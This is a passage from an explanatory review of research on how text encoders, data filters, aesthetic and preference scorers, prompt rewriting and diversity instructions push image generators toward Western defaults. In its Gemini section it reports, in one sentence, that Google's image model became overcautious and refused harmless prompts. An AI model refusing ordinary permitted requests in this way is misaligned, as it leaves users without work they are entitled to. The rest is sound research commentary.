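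In these cases the model has learned something about Finland, but it applies that knowledge to a German because of how the prompt is written. Training it on more pictures of Germans wouldn't fix this. The fault seems to arise in the text encoder. When the researchers generated pictures from the encoder's intermediate layers in two models, the prompt's language had a small effect in the early layers and a larger one in the later layers. In Kandinsky 3, the effect then faded for European languages but kept growing for most Asian ones. The researchers suggest that an encoder with too little training in a language relies on the surface features of the text instead of its meaning.

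Most of this evidence concerns pictures of people. A smaller test with houses in seven languages gave very similar results, with a correlation of 0.876, so the pattern probably extends to at least some scenes.

This seems to contradict Shi and colleagues, who found that prompts in local languages produced too little local detail. Part of the explanation is that AltDiffusion, which appears in both studies, was the one model that mostly followed the named culture rather than the prompt's language. It makes sense that it would draw an ordinary metal box when the prompt is in Turkish but doesn't mention Turkey. The models may also use more clichés when drawing people than when drawing boxes and milk jugs.

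The effect of language may be fading. Lyu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Values Are Generated?*, tested six recent systems on everyday situations, such as a teacher talking with students. They looked at the values in the pictures, such as whether people seemed equal or followed a hierarchy, instead of the objects. Each value is scored from −1 to +1, and a change of 0.1 is roughly a shift of ten pictures in every hundred.

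Changing the prompt from English to Chinese moved no value by more than 0.09 on average across the systems. Changing the setting from the United States to China had a larger effect, moving the pictures 0.31 towards hierarchy and 0.22 away from individualism when the prompts were in English. In one example, a guest chatted face to face with a host in the American setting, but bowed slightly and offered an item with both hands in the Chinese one. The test can't distinguish an accurate depiction from a cliché.

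Specifying the United States hardly changed the pictures, with no average shift above 0.06 in English. Pictures with no named country were generally closer to the American ones than to the Chinese ones. This suggests that the default persists in current systems, although the United States was again the only Western country in the comparison. The evidence also concerns manners and relationships, not school buses or breakfasts. The researchers compared their automatic judgements with human ones on only 20 pictures.

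### What do successful remedies prove?

If a model improves after training on a small number of local pictures, that does not prove it lacked the knowledge in them. In *SCoFT*, Liu, Schaldenbrand and colleagues (2024) asked residents of China, South Korea, India, Mexico and Nigeria to choose and caption 150 to 200 pictures for each country, then used the pictures to train Stable Diffusion further.

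Their method also used the model's own mistakes. For each local picture, the original model drew its version of the same scene, with a similar layout. Training then reduced this quantity:

loss = max(0, *d*(new, local) − λ × *d*(new, original) + *m*)

Here *d* is the difference between two pictures as measured by a separate vision model, λ sets the weight of the original model's picture, and *m* is a fixed margin. The loss falls as the new picture becomes more like the local one and less like the original model's.

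In a survey, 51 people from the five countries ranked pictures from four versions of the model, with 1 as the best. The average rank for how well the pictures represented their culture improved from 3.07 for the original model to 1.84 for the full method. The full method's pictures also looked more modern, whereas the original model often drew traditional buildings as run-down.

A couple of hundred pictures can't contain everything a model would need to know about Nigeria, so they may have worked mainly by steering it towards things it had already learned. Another result fits this explanation. A version trained on the same local pictures, but without the push away from the original model's mistakes, had an average rank of only 2.35. That push seems to have helped beyond what the local pictures taught the model.

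But the training may have added knowledge too, and this experiment can't separate the two effects. Another experiment could train a model only on Nigerian buildings and then test it on Nigerian food. If its pictures of the food improved, the model must already have had unused knowledge of it. Rankings also only compare pictures with each other, so even the top-ranked picture could be inaccurate.

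The survey also provides little evidence about American defaults, because Liu and colleagues aimed mainly to improve pictures for prompts that name a culture. For prompts that don't, they give only a few examples, in which "a photo of a person" produced a more varied set of people.

Another remedy changes how a model generates images without retraining it. The method in *Improving Geo-diversity of Generated Images with Contextualized Vendi Score Guidance* (2024) steers a pretrained model at intervals, as it turns noise into a picture, towards a higher Vendi score, the measure of variety that Basu and colleagues applied to training pictures. It uses a few real photographs as a guide to what the variety should look like.

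If steering alone makes a model draw a wider range of believable stoves or houses, the model must already have been able to draw most of them. That would be evidence that the model has knowledge it doesn't use, but weaker evidence than the amplification result, because the real photographs also supply some information.

The choice of photographs also matters. The researchers tested with two collections. Residents of each region took the pictures in GeoDE, while those in DollarStreet came from travelling photographers who paid special attention to disadvantaged and isolated areas. A model guided by DollarStreet might draw fewer American suburbs but more poverty.

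## How do developers' filters and preference tuning shape what a scene looks like?

Filters and preference tuning seem to make generated scenes more polished, cheerful and Western. There is much less evidence that they make scenes more American. Researchers have measured what the filters keep and which pictures the scoring models rate higher, but nobody seems to have compared the festival or breakfast scenes a generator produces by default before and after these steps.

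### What do caption filters leave out?

Developers who keep only English captions lose most of the web's pictures of some regions, as the counts for Spanish and Hindi captions showed. A filter can have a similar effect even without a rule about language. The makers of LAION and DataComp used CLIP, a model that turns pictures and text into comparable numbers, to score how well each picture matched its caption, and discarded pairs that scored below a threshold.

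Hong, Kohno and colleagues (2024), in *Who's in and who's out?*, audited this filter on the 12.8 billion pairs from which DataComp's makers chose their training set. The filter keeps the top 30%. In a sample of 100,000 captions, 35.5% were in English, and 48% of those passed, which implies that only about 20% of the others did. Filtering therefore raised the English share from about a third of the captions to well over half. This is probably because CLIP learned from English captions, so it is poor at judging whether a Thai caption fits its picture.

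Pictures from websites with non-Western country domains also failed more often. When Hong and colleagues looked only at English text, the gap between Western and non-Western countries was smaller, which suggests that language accounts for much of the gap. The filter also passes commercial pictures more often. Stock-photo sites had the highest pass rate of any category, 20 percentage points above the next.

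Pouget, Beyer and colleagues (2024), in *No Filter*, tested what a model loses when it learns only from English captions. They trained one set of models on image-caption pairs in English and another on pairs from the whole web, with non-English captions translated into English. Each model saw 10 billion pairs. These models recognise images but don't generate them.

| Test | English captions only | Whole web, translated |
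|---|---|---|
| Landmarks around the world | 43.8% | 49.5% |
| Household items around the world | 48.5% | 50.0% |
| ImageNet, a standard Western-oriented test | 70.4% | 68.2% |

A developer who looked only at ImageNet scores would choose the English data, which may be why training on English data is so common. But models trained on it did worse on landmarks. They confused the Milad Tower in Iran with the CN Tower in Toronto, and São Paulo's cathedral with a basilica in Montreal. Both wrong answers are in Canada, so they show a bias towards the West or English-speaking countries, not towards the United States in particular.

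The problem also seems fixable. Models trained first on the whole web and then briefly on English-only data could match the English-only models on the standard tests, and still did better on the global ones. Pouget and colleagues didn't check whether the same is true of image generators.

### Whose taste did LAION's predictor learn?

LAION's aesthetic predictor is a small model that uses CLIP's numerical representation of a picture to estimate how much people would like it, from 1 to 10. It is probably the best documented aesthetic predictor. Taylor and colleagues reconstructed its history from code, a blog post and an unlisted YouTube video. LAION's founder, the German schoolteacher Christoph Schuhmann, built it alone. In the video, he says he picked the model's design by looking at the results and weighted the training data according to his "subjective taste".

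The ratings came from three collections:

| Collection | Images | Who rated them | Average ratings per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| AVA | 255,530 photographs | Users of an English-language photo contest site, 2002–2012 | 210 |
| Simulacra Aesthetic Captions | 146,372 AI-generated images | 294 AI enthusiasts | 1.2 |
| LAION-Logos | 26,730 web images | 18 AI enthusiasts | 1.5 |

The 50 most active volunteers supplied 87.4% of the ratings in the second collection, so it is less broad than it looks. In the second and third collections, at least half of the images had only one rating, so one person's opinion could determine an image's score.

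No one surveyed where these people lived. The documentation for Simulacra Aesthetic Captions assumes that its raters were mostly in the United States and Europe. Taylor and colleagues infer from the site's language, and from who had internet access at the time, that the photographers were mostly Western. Both claims are reasonable, but neither shows what share of the raters were American.

In the photography site's contests, voters judged each picture against a theme, such as skyscapes, and pictures for unpleasant themes like fear tended to get lower scores. The predictor doesn't use the themes, so it may have learned to give gloomy pictures lower scores.

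### What does the predictor score highly?

Taylor and colleagues ran the predictor on 249,351 images of works in the Metropolitan Museum of Art in New York. Only 177 scored 6.5 or more, a common cut-off for high quality.

| Department | Images | Median score | Scored 6 or more | Scored 6.5 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Paintings | 2,289 | 5.73 | 483 | 35 |
| Photographs | 6,685 | 5.40 | 548 | 15 |
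| Drawings and Prints | 60,889 | 5.06 | 435 | 13 |
| Asian Art | 30,597 | 4.93 | 1,240 | 60 |
| The American Wing | 12,292 | 4.86 | 474 | 49 |
| European Sculpture and Decorative Arts | 37,709 | 4.72 | 12 | 1 |
| Africa, the Ancient Americas and Oceania | 6,191 | 4.71 | 0 | 0 |
| Islamic Art | 13,054 | 4.56 | 15 | 0 |
| Greek and Roman Art | 30,011 | 4.29 | 7 | 0 |

No African, Oceanian or Islamic work reached 6.5. Taylor and colleagues call this an "imperial gaze" that judges art by white, Western tastes. The table partly supports this. European paintings scored far higher than anything else, but Greek and Roman art, which is central to the Western tradition, had the lowest median and no high scores.

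Much of the pattern probably comes from the difference between flat pictures and objects. The predictor was trained mainly on photographs, and it gives low scores to pictures of vases, statues and furniture wherever they were made. Only one of the 37,709 European sculptures and decorative objects reached 6.5. At the lower cut-off of 6, 0.11% of the Islamic art images passed, compared with 0.03% of the European objects. None of the African and Oceanian department's 6,191 images reached 6, but at the European rate only about two would have.

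Japanese art is the clearest exception to a simple Western bias. The 177 top images included 60 Japanese woodblock prints, and the two artists with the most images were the printmakers Hokusai and Hiroshige, with 55 between them. Taylor and colleagues point out that Japanese art has long fascinated Western artists, so a Western rater might well like it. That may be true, but it is hard to test an explanation that covers both high and low scores for non-Western art.

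American art had no consistent advantage either. At a cutoff of 6.5, 0.40% of works in the American Wing passed, against 0.20% in Asian Art, but at a cutoff of 6 Asian Art was slightly ahead. In a second collection of 81,444 mostly modern Western artworks, the predictor rated two French painters of city scenes most highly. It gave 6.5 or more to 208 of 214 works by Edouard Cortès and 168 of 170 by Antoine Blanchard, but to none of the 107 works by the American artist Andy Warhol. These results fit well with Taylor and colleagues' suggestion that the predictor actually measures photorealism.

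They also checked which words were unusually common in the captions of highly rated web pictures, using a measure called pointwise mutual information:

PMI = log(share of highly rated captions with the word ÷ share of all captions with the word)

PMI is positive for words that are more common among the highly rated captions and negative for words that are less common. Captions that mentioned Asian or African communities were more likely to be in the 6.5 group than those that mentioned Europeans. Mentions of Hindus, Buddhists and Christians were also relatively common in that group, while mentions of Jews and Muslims were relatively rare. These results don't fit well with the idea that the predictor simply removes non-Western people, but they are weak evidence that it favors them, because people rarely write "European" under a picture of Europeans, and a search for "white" would also find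 white walls and wedding dresses.

The 6.5 cut-off matters less for training than it might seem. Only about 1 in 2,000 pictures in LAION's aesthetic dataset reached it, and developers mostly use those pictures to fine-tune models and test new methods. The full dataset kept everything that scored 4.5 or more. The median African or Oceanian work in the museum scored 4.71, so most of those works would have met the 4.5 cut-off.

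Paintings and vases are also very different from scenes of festivals and breakfasts. A better test here would score ordinary photographs of the same subject from many countries and count how many from each country pass the filter.

### Where do preference raters live?

LAION's predictor looks only at the picture. A preference model also takes the prompt into account, and it learns from people's choices between two pictures. It gives each picture a score *r*, and developers usually train it to fit this formula:

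P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*r*A − *r*B))

If picture A scores one point more than B, the model expects 73% of people to choose A.

Tuning a generator towards higher scores can turn a small majority's preference into the default. Suppose 60% of raters prefer a picture of pancakes for "breakfast" and 40% prefer rice porridge. The pancakes would score about 0.4 points more, and a generator tuned only to maximise its score would draw pancakes every time. Developers usually limit how far tuning can change a model, so the real effect should be smaller. Unlike sharpening, though, tuning can change which countries appear most often, because it rewards what raters like even if the training data contains more of something else.

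It would therefore help to know where the raters live, but developers often don't say. *HPSv3* (Ma, Shui and colleagues, 2025) describes a recent preference model built from about 1.5 million comparisons. Before people could rate pictures, they had to agree with professional artists on at least 16 of 20 test pairs. For most of the new ratings, 9 to 19 people judged each pair, and the team trained only on pairs where its confidence in the raters' agreement was above 95%. The real photographs in the collection had also been selected using an aesthetic predictor, so one model's learned preferences can pass into the next.

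Ma and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't collect information on raters' cultural backgrounds. The paper for the previous version, *Human Preference Score v2* (2023), describes its raters as average people with no training in art, which reveals little about their cultural backgrounds. The institutions behind the newer model are mostly in Hong Kong and Shanghai, so it would be a mistake to assume its raters were American.

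Some preference data comes from all over the world. *Finding the Subjective Truth* (2024) collected 2 million votes on generated images. Its raters were spread across continents in roughly the same proportions as the world's population, though Africa was overrepresented and Asia slightly underrepresented.

A worldwide group of raters wouldn't necessarily make images more accurate, though. For *Towards Geographic Inclusion in the Evaluation of Text-to-Image Models* (2024), Hall, Bell and colleagues collected over 65,000 annotations from people in Africa, Europe and Southeast Asia. The annotators judged real and generated pictures of six everyday things, such as cars and cooking pots. People from different regions agreed less about which picture was more appealing than about which pictures looked alike. Outsiders were also more likely than locals to accept a stereotype, such as a rural African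 scene with rudimentary buildings, as typical of a region.

Most people in a worldwide group are outsiders to any one country, such as Nigeria. If those outsiders prefer pictures that match their idea of Nigeria, tuning on their preferences could make Nigerian scenes more stereotyped without making them more American. This remains a guess, because Hall and colleagues asked about typicality and appeal separately.

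### Do the scorers prefer certain people or just clean pictures?

*Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards* (Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett, 2026) reports that people confuse an attractive face with a good picture. The researchers asked 47 people to rank sets of four faces and told them that all the faces were AI-generated, although half were real photographs. Even between two real photographs, people tended to give the higher rank to the face they found more attractive. The effect was weaker, but still present, when the researchers asked about image quality instead of aesthetic preference.

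Preference models also tended to give attractive faces higher scores. Mannering and colleagues used software to change 40 features of 100 faces, one at a time, and recorded how the scores changed. In four of the five preference models, attractiveness had the strongest correlation with the score, between 0.49 and 0.68. LAION's predictor, included for comparison, showed no clear pattern.

Xu (2026) argues instead, in *Fidelity Preference, Not Demographic Preference*, that an apparent preference for certain people may be a preference for undamaged pictures. Xu lightened or darkened only the skin in 210 real photographs of faces. LAION's predictor and the preference model PickScore scored the photographs highest at or near their original state, and lower when the skin was changed in either direction. Changing the lightness of the rest of the picture lowered the scores by a similar amount, so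 the drop doesn't seem to be specific to skin.

Xu also showed that AI-generated test images can be misleading. LAION's predictor seemed to strongly favor darker skin in generated faces, but in real faces it favored lighter skin, and by much less.

The two papers conflict less than their titles suggest. Xu varied only the lightness of skin, which has little to do with attractiveness, and the fidelity pattern appeared on real faces in only two of the four scorers. Xu's objection that editing can distort the scores may apply to Mannering's software-edited faces, but not to the ranking experiment, which compared unedited photographs. Probably, people and preference models rate attractive faces higher, and some scorers also penalise signs of editing.

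The most relevant evidence on ethnicity, rather than attractiveness, comes from *Bias at the End of the Score* by Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues (2026). They started with random noise that would produce, for example, an Asian woman when the prompt was "a photo of a doctor". They then adjusted the noise step by step to raise a scoring model's score, without changing the prompt or the generator. With the preference model HPS, 89.2% of the people who had not looked White at the start looked White at the end. The figure was 76.1% for ImageReward, another preference model, and 36.2% for CLIP. People who had looked White at the start mostly still did at the end.

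This is strong evidence that some scorers can make pictures more likely to show White people when the prompt leaves ethnicity open. It could help explain the White figures at Holi celebrations in the South Asian study, though nobody has shown that those models used such a scorer. We can infer little about Americanisation from it, since a White doctor could be in Oslo and a Black doctor in Atlanta. The method also differs from ordinary tuning because it adjusts one picture at a time. Xu says the skin-lightness results neither confirm nor refute these findings.

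Preference data is a plausible source of such biases. *From Preferences to Prejudice* (2025) traces gender and ethnic biases in scoring models to the human preference data used to train them.

### What does tuning change in the same model?

Researchers can isolate the effect of tuning by comparing two versions of one generator. Guo, Qian and colleagues (2026) did this in *Position* as part of their argument that tuning every model towards one idea of beauty narrows artistic expression. They say such tuning puts developers' values ahead of the user's request and treats the average rater's taste as if everybody shared it.

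Researchers wrote 300 prompts that asked for conventionally unattractive qualities, such as poor lighting or clashing colours. They tested DanceFlux, a version of FLUX.1-dev with extra tuning towards a preference model's scores. About 64% of the time, its picture matched the unusual prompt no better than the picture it had made from the ordinary version. When the preference model HPSv3 was used to choose which of two pictures fitted the unusual prompt, it was right 38% of the time, compared with 97% for BLIP, an older model with no preference training.

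Faces showed the same problem. The researchers requested people with particular emotions and used BLIP to score how clearly each face showed the right one, from 0 to 1:

| Model | Angry | Sad | Happy |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1-dev | 0.51 | 0.48 | 0.50 |
| DanceFlux | 0.27 | 0.36 | 0.61 |
| Nano Banana | 0.84 | 0.70 | 0.60 |

Extra tuning made the model better at happy faces and much worse at angry ones. This suggests that tuning could also have caused the smiles that Gurfinkel called American. A model might make people cheerful because raters like cheerful pictures, even if its training photographs were full of serious faces. The result doesn't show whether this happened with Midjourney, because the prompt asked for smiles and the company's tuning methods are private.

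Nano Banana's results show that a commercial model can make attractive pictures and still follow an unusual request. Flux Krea, a relative of FLUX.1-dev that its developers tuned to their own team's taste, also followed the unusual prompts better than FLUX.1-dev did. The problem therefore seems to come from how strongly developers tune a model and whose taste they use. Pleasing most people is a fair reason for a default when a prompt specifies little, such as "a festival", but a much weaker one when the user has asked for something specific.

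Guo and colleagues think that FLUX.1-dev, the model that drew large, polished suburban houses for Nigeria, has probably had some aesthetic tuning. In the study by Hall and colleagues, people tended to find new and pristine objects more appealing than dirty or plain ones, so tuning could have led the model to draw expensive houses instead of ordinary Nigerian ones. This is only a hypothesis, because the training data could contain the same bias and no one has published the house pictures from an untuned version.

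Developers could also tune generators to include details that people from a culture would expect without being told, such as the sacred fire at a Hindu wedding. Chang and Chen (2026), in *Debiasing Text-to-Image Evaluation via Implicit Cultural Alignment Reward Modeling*, built a scoring model that rewards such details. It chose the culturally preferred picture 83.5% of the time, compared with 76.8% for the best existing scorer they tested. They tested it on only about 500 of their 3,323 pairs, and they haven't yet used the scores to tune a generator.

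### Do differences between platforms show developers' influence?

Varghese (2025), in *Platform Vernaculars*, analysed 306 generated images and argued that each platform has its own recognisable visual style. Visual professionals could identify images from Flux 82% of the time, from Midjourney 78% and from Stable Diffusion 71%. The choice of platform explained 54% of the variation in how the images looked. That figure is a statistic called eta squared:

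η² = variation between platforms ÷ total variation

The value would be 1 if each platform always produced a single look of its own, and 0 if the platforms' images were the same on average. A value of 0.54 is large. It shows that the platforms differ but not why, because Flux and Midjourney have different training data as well as different filters, tuning and prompt handling, and any of these could produce a distinct style. The comparison between FLUX.1-dev and DanceFlux covers only one pair of models, but it is much better evidence of developers' influence because both versions share the same original training.

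The 54% also concerns visual style, which may have little to do with geography. If two platforms both produced an American street for "a street", one in moody colours and the other in bright ones, the platform would still explain most of the variation in style. Varghese also reports that 73% of the people in images from neutral prompts fitted "Western" defaults. If that figure is similar on every platform, it would suggest a shared cause, such as similar web data.

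### Is any of this evidence specifically American?

Most of these studies measure the use of English, Western art, White faces, attractive people or a commercial finish rather than Americanness. A few results refer to the United States, but they are weaker than they first appear.

Hong and colleagues found that most of the websites in their sample had servers in the United States, both before and after filtering. But a website's server may be far from its users, and the location recorded for it can depend on where the researcher connects from. American news sites passed the filter at high rates, but so did British ones.

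Abdel Magid and colleagues compared scoring models with US employment statistics. The models tended to score men higher for jobs that mostly men do in the United States, and women higher for jobs that mostly women do. This pattern may not be specifically American, because many other countries also have mostly female nurses and mostly male mechanics, and the researchers didn't check whether another country's statistics would fit as well.

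A company that has kept earlier versions of its model could test the effect of tuning directly and fairly cheaply. It could generate "a festival", "a house" and "a breakfast" before and after each stage of tuning, then ask people in several countries, including the United States, Canada, Britain and Australia, which pictures look like home. If tuning made the pictures more familiar to Americans but not to the others, that would be good evidence that developers' choices had Americanised them. If the pictures became more familiar to all four groups equally, the change would be towards a Western or English-speaking look. Testing the filters would cost more, because the company would have to train a new model without them.

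## What do prompt rewriting and diversity instructions change?

Prompt rewriting can change any part of a scene, because the image model receives the rewritten prompt instead of the user's. In published examples, it mostly adds clichés about the place the user named and rarely adds American details to scenes set in other countries. Diversity instructions, which tell a product to vary the people it draws, can make images of people more varied but can also make those of historical groups less accurate. Companies have published very little about whether these instructions affect streets, food or festivals.

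### How does a product alter a request?

OpenAI's programming interface returned DALL-E 3's rewritten prompts along with the images, so Alsudais could compare them with the originals. One of the requests was for an image of "a couple from Saudi Arabia cooking a meal in their home". DALL-E 3 received a much more specific prompt:

| Detail | User's prompt | Rewritten prompt |
|---|---|---|
| People | A couple from Saudi Arabia | A Middle-Eastern couple with "fond smiles" |
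| Clothes | Not mentioned | Traditional Saudi attire |
| Food | A meal | A traditional Saudi dish |
| Setting | Their home | A kitchen with geometric patterns and wooden cabinets |

The user hadn't asked for any of the additions, including the smiles. An ordinary flat in Riyadh might have a plain kitchen and a couple in T-shirts, but the new prompt rules that out.

According to Microsoft's *Prompt transformation*, a help page for cloud customers, prompt rewriting was supposed to make DALL-E 3's images safer, more detailed and more diverse. Customers couldn't switch it off. In Microsoft's example, "Watercolor painting of the Seattle skyline" gained a sunset, the Space Needle and snow-covered Mount Rainier. The added landmarks are American, but the prompt had already named an American city, and the language model that rewrote it filled the scene with well-known features of that place.

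A product could also translate the prompt at this point, as some people suspected the Chinese company Baidu of doing.

### Why did OpenAI add diversity instructions?

In July 2022, OpenAI changed how DALL-E 2 handled prompts that described a person without specifying race or gender, such as "firefighter". The company said in *Reducing bias and improving safety in DALL·E 2* that it wanted the people in the images to reflect the world's population more accurately. In its internal tests, users became 12 times as likely to say that the images included people of diverse backgrounds. OpenAI didn't give the underlying percentages, so the rise could have been from 1% to 12% or from 8% to 96%. It said only that the technique worked "at the system level", which suggests a change outside the image model itself.

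The company was more open about DALL-E 3. It reported in the *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023), a safety document, that people in images from an early trial were mostly White, young and female, and that there was a general tendency towards a "Western point-of-view". In response, OpenAI adjusted the instructions ChatGPT follows when rewriting prompts so that it would describe a wider range of people when the user hadn't specified any.

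OpenAI compared several versions of this system using a score for how well the rewritten prompts followed its guidelines. The score has no meaning on its own, but a higher one is better:

| Version | Score |
|---|---|
| Original instructions | 60.8 |
| Adjusted instructions | 64.0 |
| Adjusted instructions, plus a second rewrite by a specially trained model | 77.1 |

OpenAI launched DALL-E 3 with the middle version because a second rewrite would have made the product slower and more complex. Its concern about speed therefore partly determined how diverse the images were.

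The instructions also had side effects. A prompt about "tiny potato kings" in a palace gained a middle-aged Filipino man and a young white woman with freckles. In another of OpenAI's examples, two prompts for an elderly man reading a newspaper in a park were identical except that one described him as Japanese. That word changed the blurred background as well as the man. An instruction that concerns only people can therefore move the whole scene to another country, and might sometimes replace an American default by accident.

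OpenAI acknowledged that its choices might not match the population of "every, or even any, specific culture or geographic region".

### What do current products disclose?

OpenAI still rewrites prompts. According to the documentation for its current image models, including GPT Image 2.5, the main language model automatically revises each prompt, and software developers can see the revised version. In the documentation's example, the model revised a request for a cat hugging an otter by adding an instruction to make both animals "cute and friendly". The documentation doesn't explain how the model revises a vague request for a festival or a house.

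OpenAI now publishes less about bias than it used to. Its 2025 safety document for GPT-4o's image generator had a long section on race, gender and skin tone. The *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) and the *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* have no such section and concentrate on harmful images, such as sexual or violent ones.

Google gives users of its Imagen models more control. According to Google Cloud's *Use prompt rewriter*, rewriting is on by default for Imagen 4 and one version of Imagen 3, but users can switch it off. They can therefore run the same prompt with and without rewriting, which DALL-E 3's users couldn't do. They can see the rewritten prompt only if the original had fewer than 30 words. Google's newer Gemini image models are less transparent, and Alsudais couldn't get rewritten prompts for the one in the study.

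Newer products, including Nano Banana 2 and ChatGPT Images 2.0, can also search the web. A Google product manager quoted in SiliconANGLE (2026) said that Nano Banana 2 uses Gemini's general knowledge along with information and images from live searches. If someone requests an image of a festival in Ghana, the result may depend partly on which pages the search finds. Those pages could make up for a lack of Ghanaian training images, but they could also introduce clichés that rank highly in search results.

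### Does rewriting put people in traditional dress?

Alsudais's study provides the most detailed evidence on how a rewriter handles nationality. It covered five activities: cooking at home, drinking coffee in a coffee shop, jogging, playing soccer and working on a laptop. DALL-E 3 and Gemini 3 Pro Preview each generated one image per activity for each of 206 nationalities, for a total of 2,060. The original list had 209 nationalities, but OpenAI's system blocked prompts that mentioned South Sudan, and later Sudan and Myanmar.

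Traditional dress appeared in 31.1% of DALL-E 3's images and 25.7% of Gemini's, or 28.4% overall. The rate was 70.4% for the Middle East and North Africa and 65.0% for South Asia. In 15.9% of the jogging and soccer images, at least one jogger or player wore something impractical.

The word "traditional" was not in any of the original prompts, but it often appeared in DALL-E 3's rewritten ones:

| Activity | DALL-E 3's rewritten prompts with "traditional" | Both models' images with traditional dress |
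|---|---|---|
| Cooking | 88.5% | 44.7% |
| Drinking coffee | 31.5% | 42.5% |
| Jogging | 10.1% | 19.4% |
| Playing soccer | 4.3% | 23.3% |
| Working on a laptop | 1.0% | 12.1% |

The rewritten prompt included the word "traditional" for 50.3% of the DALL-E 3 images that showed traditional dress and 16.6% of those that didn't. These figures imply that about 58% of the images from prompts with the word showed traditional dress, compared with about 21% of those from prompts without it.

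The word "traditional" may not have caused the whole difference between 21% and 58%. About two-thirds of the prompts with the word were for cooking, where it often describes the food, and people may be more likely to wear traditional dress in images of cooking for other reasons. A rewriter may also use the word mostly for countries whose people the image model would have drawn in traditional dress anyway. To measure the effect, Alsudais would have had to generate images from the original prompts without rewriting.

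The image model probably contributes too, since a fifth of the images whose prompts lacked the word still showed traditional dress. Gemini also drew traditional dress in 19 of its 21 cooking images for the Middle East and North Africa, though Google may have rewritten those prompts as well.

Still, the Saudi prompt shows that OpenAI's rewriter sometimes added the clothing itself. In another case, the rewritten prompt told the image model to dress soccer players or joggers suitably for their sport "while also reflecting their cultural context". The image showed both traditional and impractical clothing, so the rewriter seems to have caused the problem even though its prompt asked for suitable clothes.

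Automatic checks could make this harder for developers to notice. Alsudais used three models, including CLIP and GPT-4.1 mini, to score how well each image matched its original prompt. All three gave higher average scores to images with traditional dress. When Alsudais removed the country from the text and scored the images again, GPT-4.1 mini and one other model gave slightly higher scores to images without traditional dress. A developer who used the scores for the original prompts to choose a rewriter could end up with one that adds more stereotypes.

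### What went wrong with Gemini in February 2024?

Google's Gemini app started generating images of people in early February 2024, and Google switched the feature off within about three weeks. According to Gizmodo's *Google Says It Got It Wrong Over Its AI Imagery* (2024), people were angry about images of Black Nazi soldiers and Black Vikings, and about Gemini's apparent refusal to draw white people.

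In *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*, Raghavan (2024), a senior vice president at Google, wrote that Google had tuned Gemini's image generator to show a range of people because its users live all over the world. Someone who asks for football players, for example, probably doesn't want them all to have the same ethnicity. But the tuning didn't make exceptions for requests where a range was clearly wrong. The model had also become more cautious than Google intended and was refusing harmless prompts.

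Google paused its feature for generating images of people and promised to test it extensively before restoring it. Its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told staff to expect new product guidelines, a better launch process and more testing, according to an NPR report published by Michigan Public (2024). Google had restored the feature by 2025, when Alsudais used a Gemini model to generate people of 206 nationalities. But neither Raghavan's post nor Pichai's promises explain what diversity instructions Google now gives its models.

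The episode shows that a developer's decision can override what a model would probably have learned from historical photographs. However, "tuned" could mean that Google trained the model further or that it changed the instructions for rewriting prompts. Raghavan stressed that the Gemini app was separate from Google's underlying models, which suggests that Google changed the instructions but doesn't prove it.

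Whether the images were Americanised is also debatable. A racially mixed group of soldiers would look normal in a photograph of today's US Army, so the images could reflect an American expectation applied to wartime Germany. But the British and French armies are mixed too, and the reports don't mention any American objects or settings.

### How much accuracy do diversity instructions cost?

Later in 2024, Wan, Wu and colleagues at the University of California, Los Angeles measured the problem that Gemini's users had noticed. In *The Factuality Tax of Diversity-Intervened Text-to-Image Generation*, they tested DALL-E 3 and Stable Diffusion 2.0 on 756 groups of people from historical events. GPT-4o proposed the events and used passages from Wikipedia to label which races or genders had taken part. Two people checked 130 of the cases and judged about 93% of the labels correct.

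The researchers generated each group with and without a diversity instruction. They tried two instructions, one that asked for diverse groups and one that said anyone could have the role, whatever their race or gender. Software then sorted the faces into seven racial groups, and the researchers calculated four scores, including these two:

accuracy = (groups correctly shown + groups correctly left out) ÷ 7

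excess diversity = (number of groups shown − number that took part) ÷ 7

Suppose everyone at an event was White, but the image shows White and Black people. Six of the seven groups are right, so the accuracy is 86%. The image shows one group too many, so the excess diversity is 14%.

These are DALL-E 3's average results for race:

| Prompt | Accuracy | Excess diversity |
|---|---|---|
| No added instruction | 64.9% | 19.0% |
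| Show diverse groups | 56.6% | 28.4% |
| Anyone could have the role | 56.4% | 31.0% |
| Show diverse groups, plus facts from Wikipedia | 68.6% | 15.0% |
| Anyone could have the role, plus facts from Wikipedia | 69.5% | 14.4% |

The instructions lowered accuracy by about 8 percentage points, but the images were already wrong about a third of the groups without them. OpenAI may have caused part of that existing error, because its interface normally rewrote DALL-E 3 prompts and may already have added some diversity.

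Wan and colleagues report more dramatic headline figures, with the instructions increasing the images' divergence from the real level of diversity by 181.66% and reducing accuracy by 11.03%. The first figure matches the average of DALL-E 3's increases of 57% for race and 307% for gender, and the gender increase is so large mainly because the divergence started at only 5.2%. All four gender scores for one instruction are also the same for DALL-E 3 as for Stable Diffusion, apparently because of a copying mistake, so the race results are a safer guide.

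The last two rows of the table are the most useful for developers. In these versions, a language model first summarised Wikipedia's information on who had taken part, then added the summary to the prompt. Accuracy rose above its original level, even with the diversity instruction still in place. Telling the language model to think step by step helped less. In some cases it recognised that only men had been present but still planned how to add women.

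Much of the problem therefore seems to come from applying one rule to every prompt, without checking whether the user left the detail open. Looking up the facts before rewriting a prompt might also help with scenes from other countries. For example, a product could look up what people eat and wear at a particular Ghanaian festival, but Wan and colleagues didn't test anything like this.

### Whose idea of diversity do the instructions follow?

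Some critics think these instructions export American concerns. The GDELT Project, which monitors news around the world, made an early version of this argument in a 2023 blog post, *Generative Image AI*. It argued that companies had mostly fixed the biases likely to make headlines in the United States, so a request for a doctor or a chief executive would produce a mix of races and genders, but that they had done little about national and religious symbols elsewhere. Its example was a poor response to a prompt for an inspirational image of Turkey full of the country's symbols and history.

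One prompt is weak evidence, and the organisation could only guess at the companies' motives. But OpenAI's own tests fit the criticism quite well. For DALL-E 3, it measured whether its rewriter added suitable descriptions of race and gender, and in 2025 it measured race, gender and skin tone. OpenAI reported no similar test for houses, food or religious buildings in either document, although it had noticed DALL-E 3's Western point of view.

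The 2025 results are also revealing. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) gives the apparent race of people in images from prompts such as "a doctor" or "a happy person":

| Apparent race | DALL-E 3 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| White | 90% | 67% |
| Black | 0% | 19% |
| East Asian | 7% | 2% |
| Latino | 1% | 5% |
| Middle Eastern | 2% | 5% |
| Indian | 0% | 2% |
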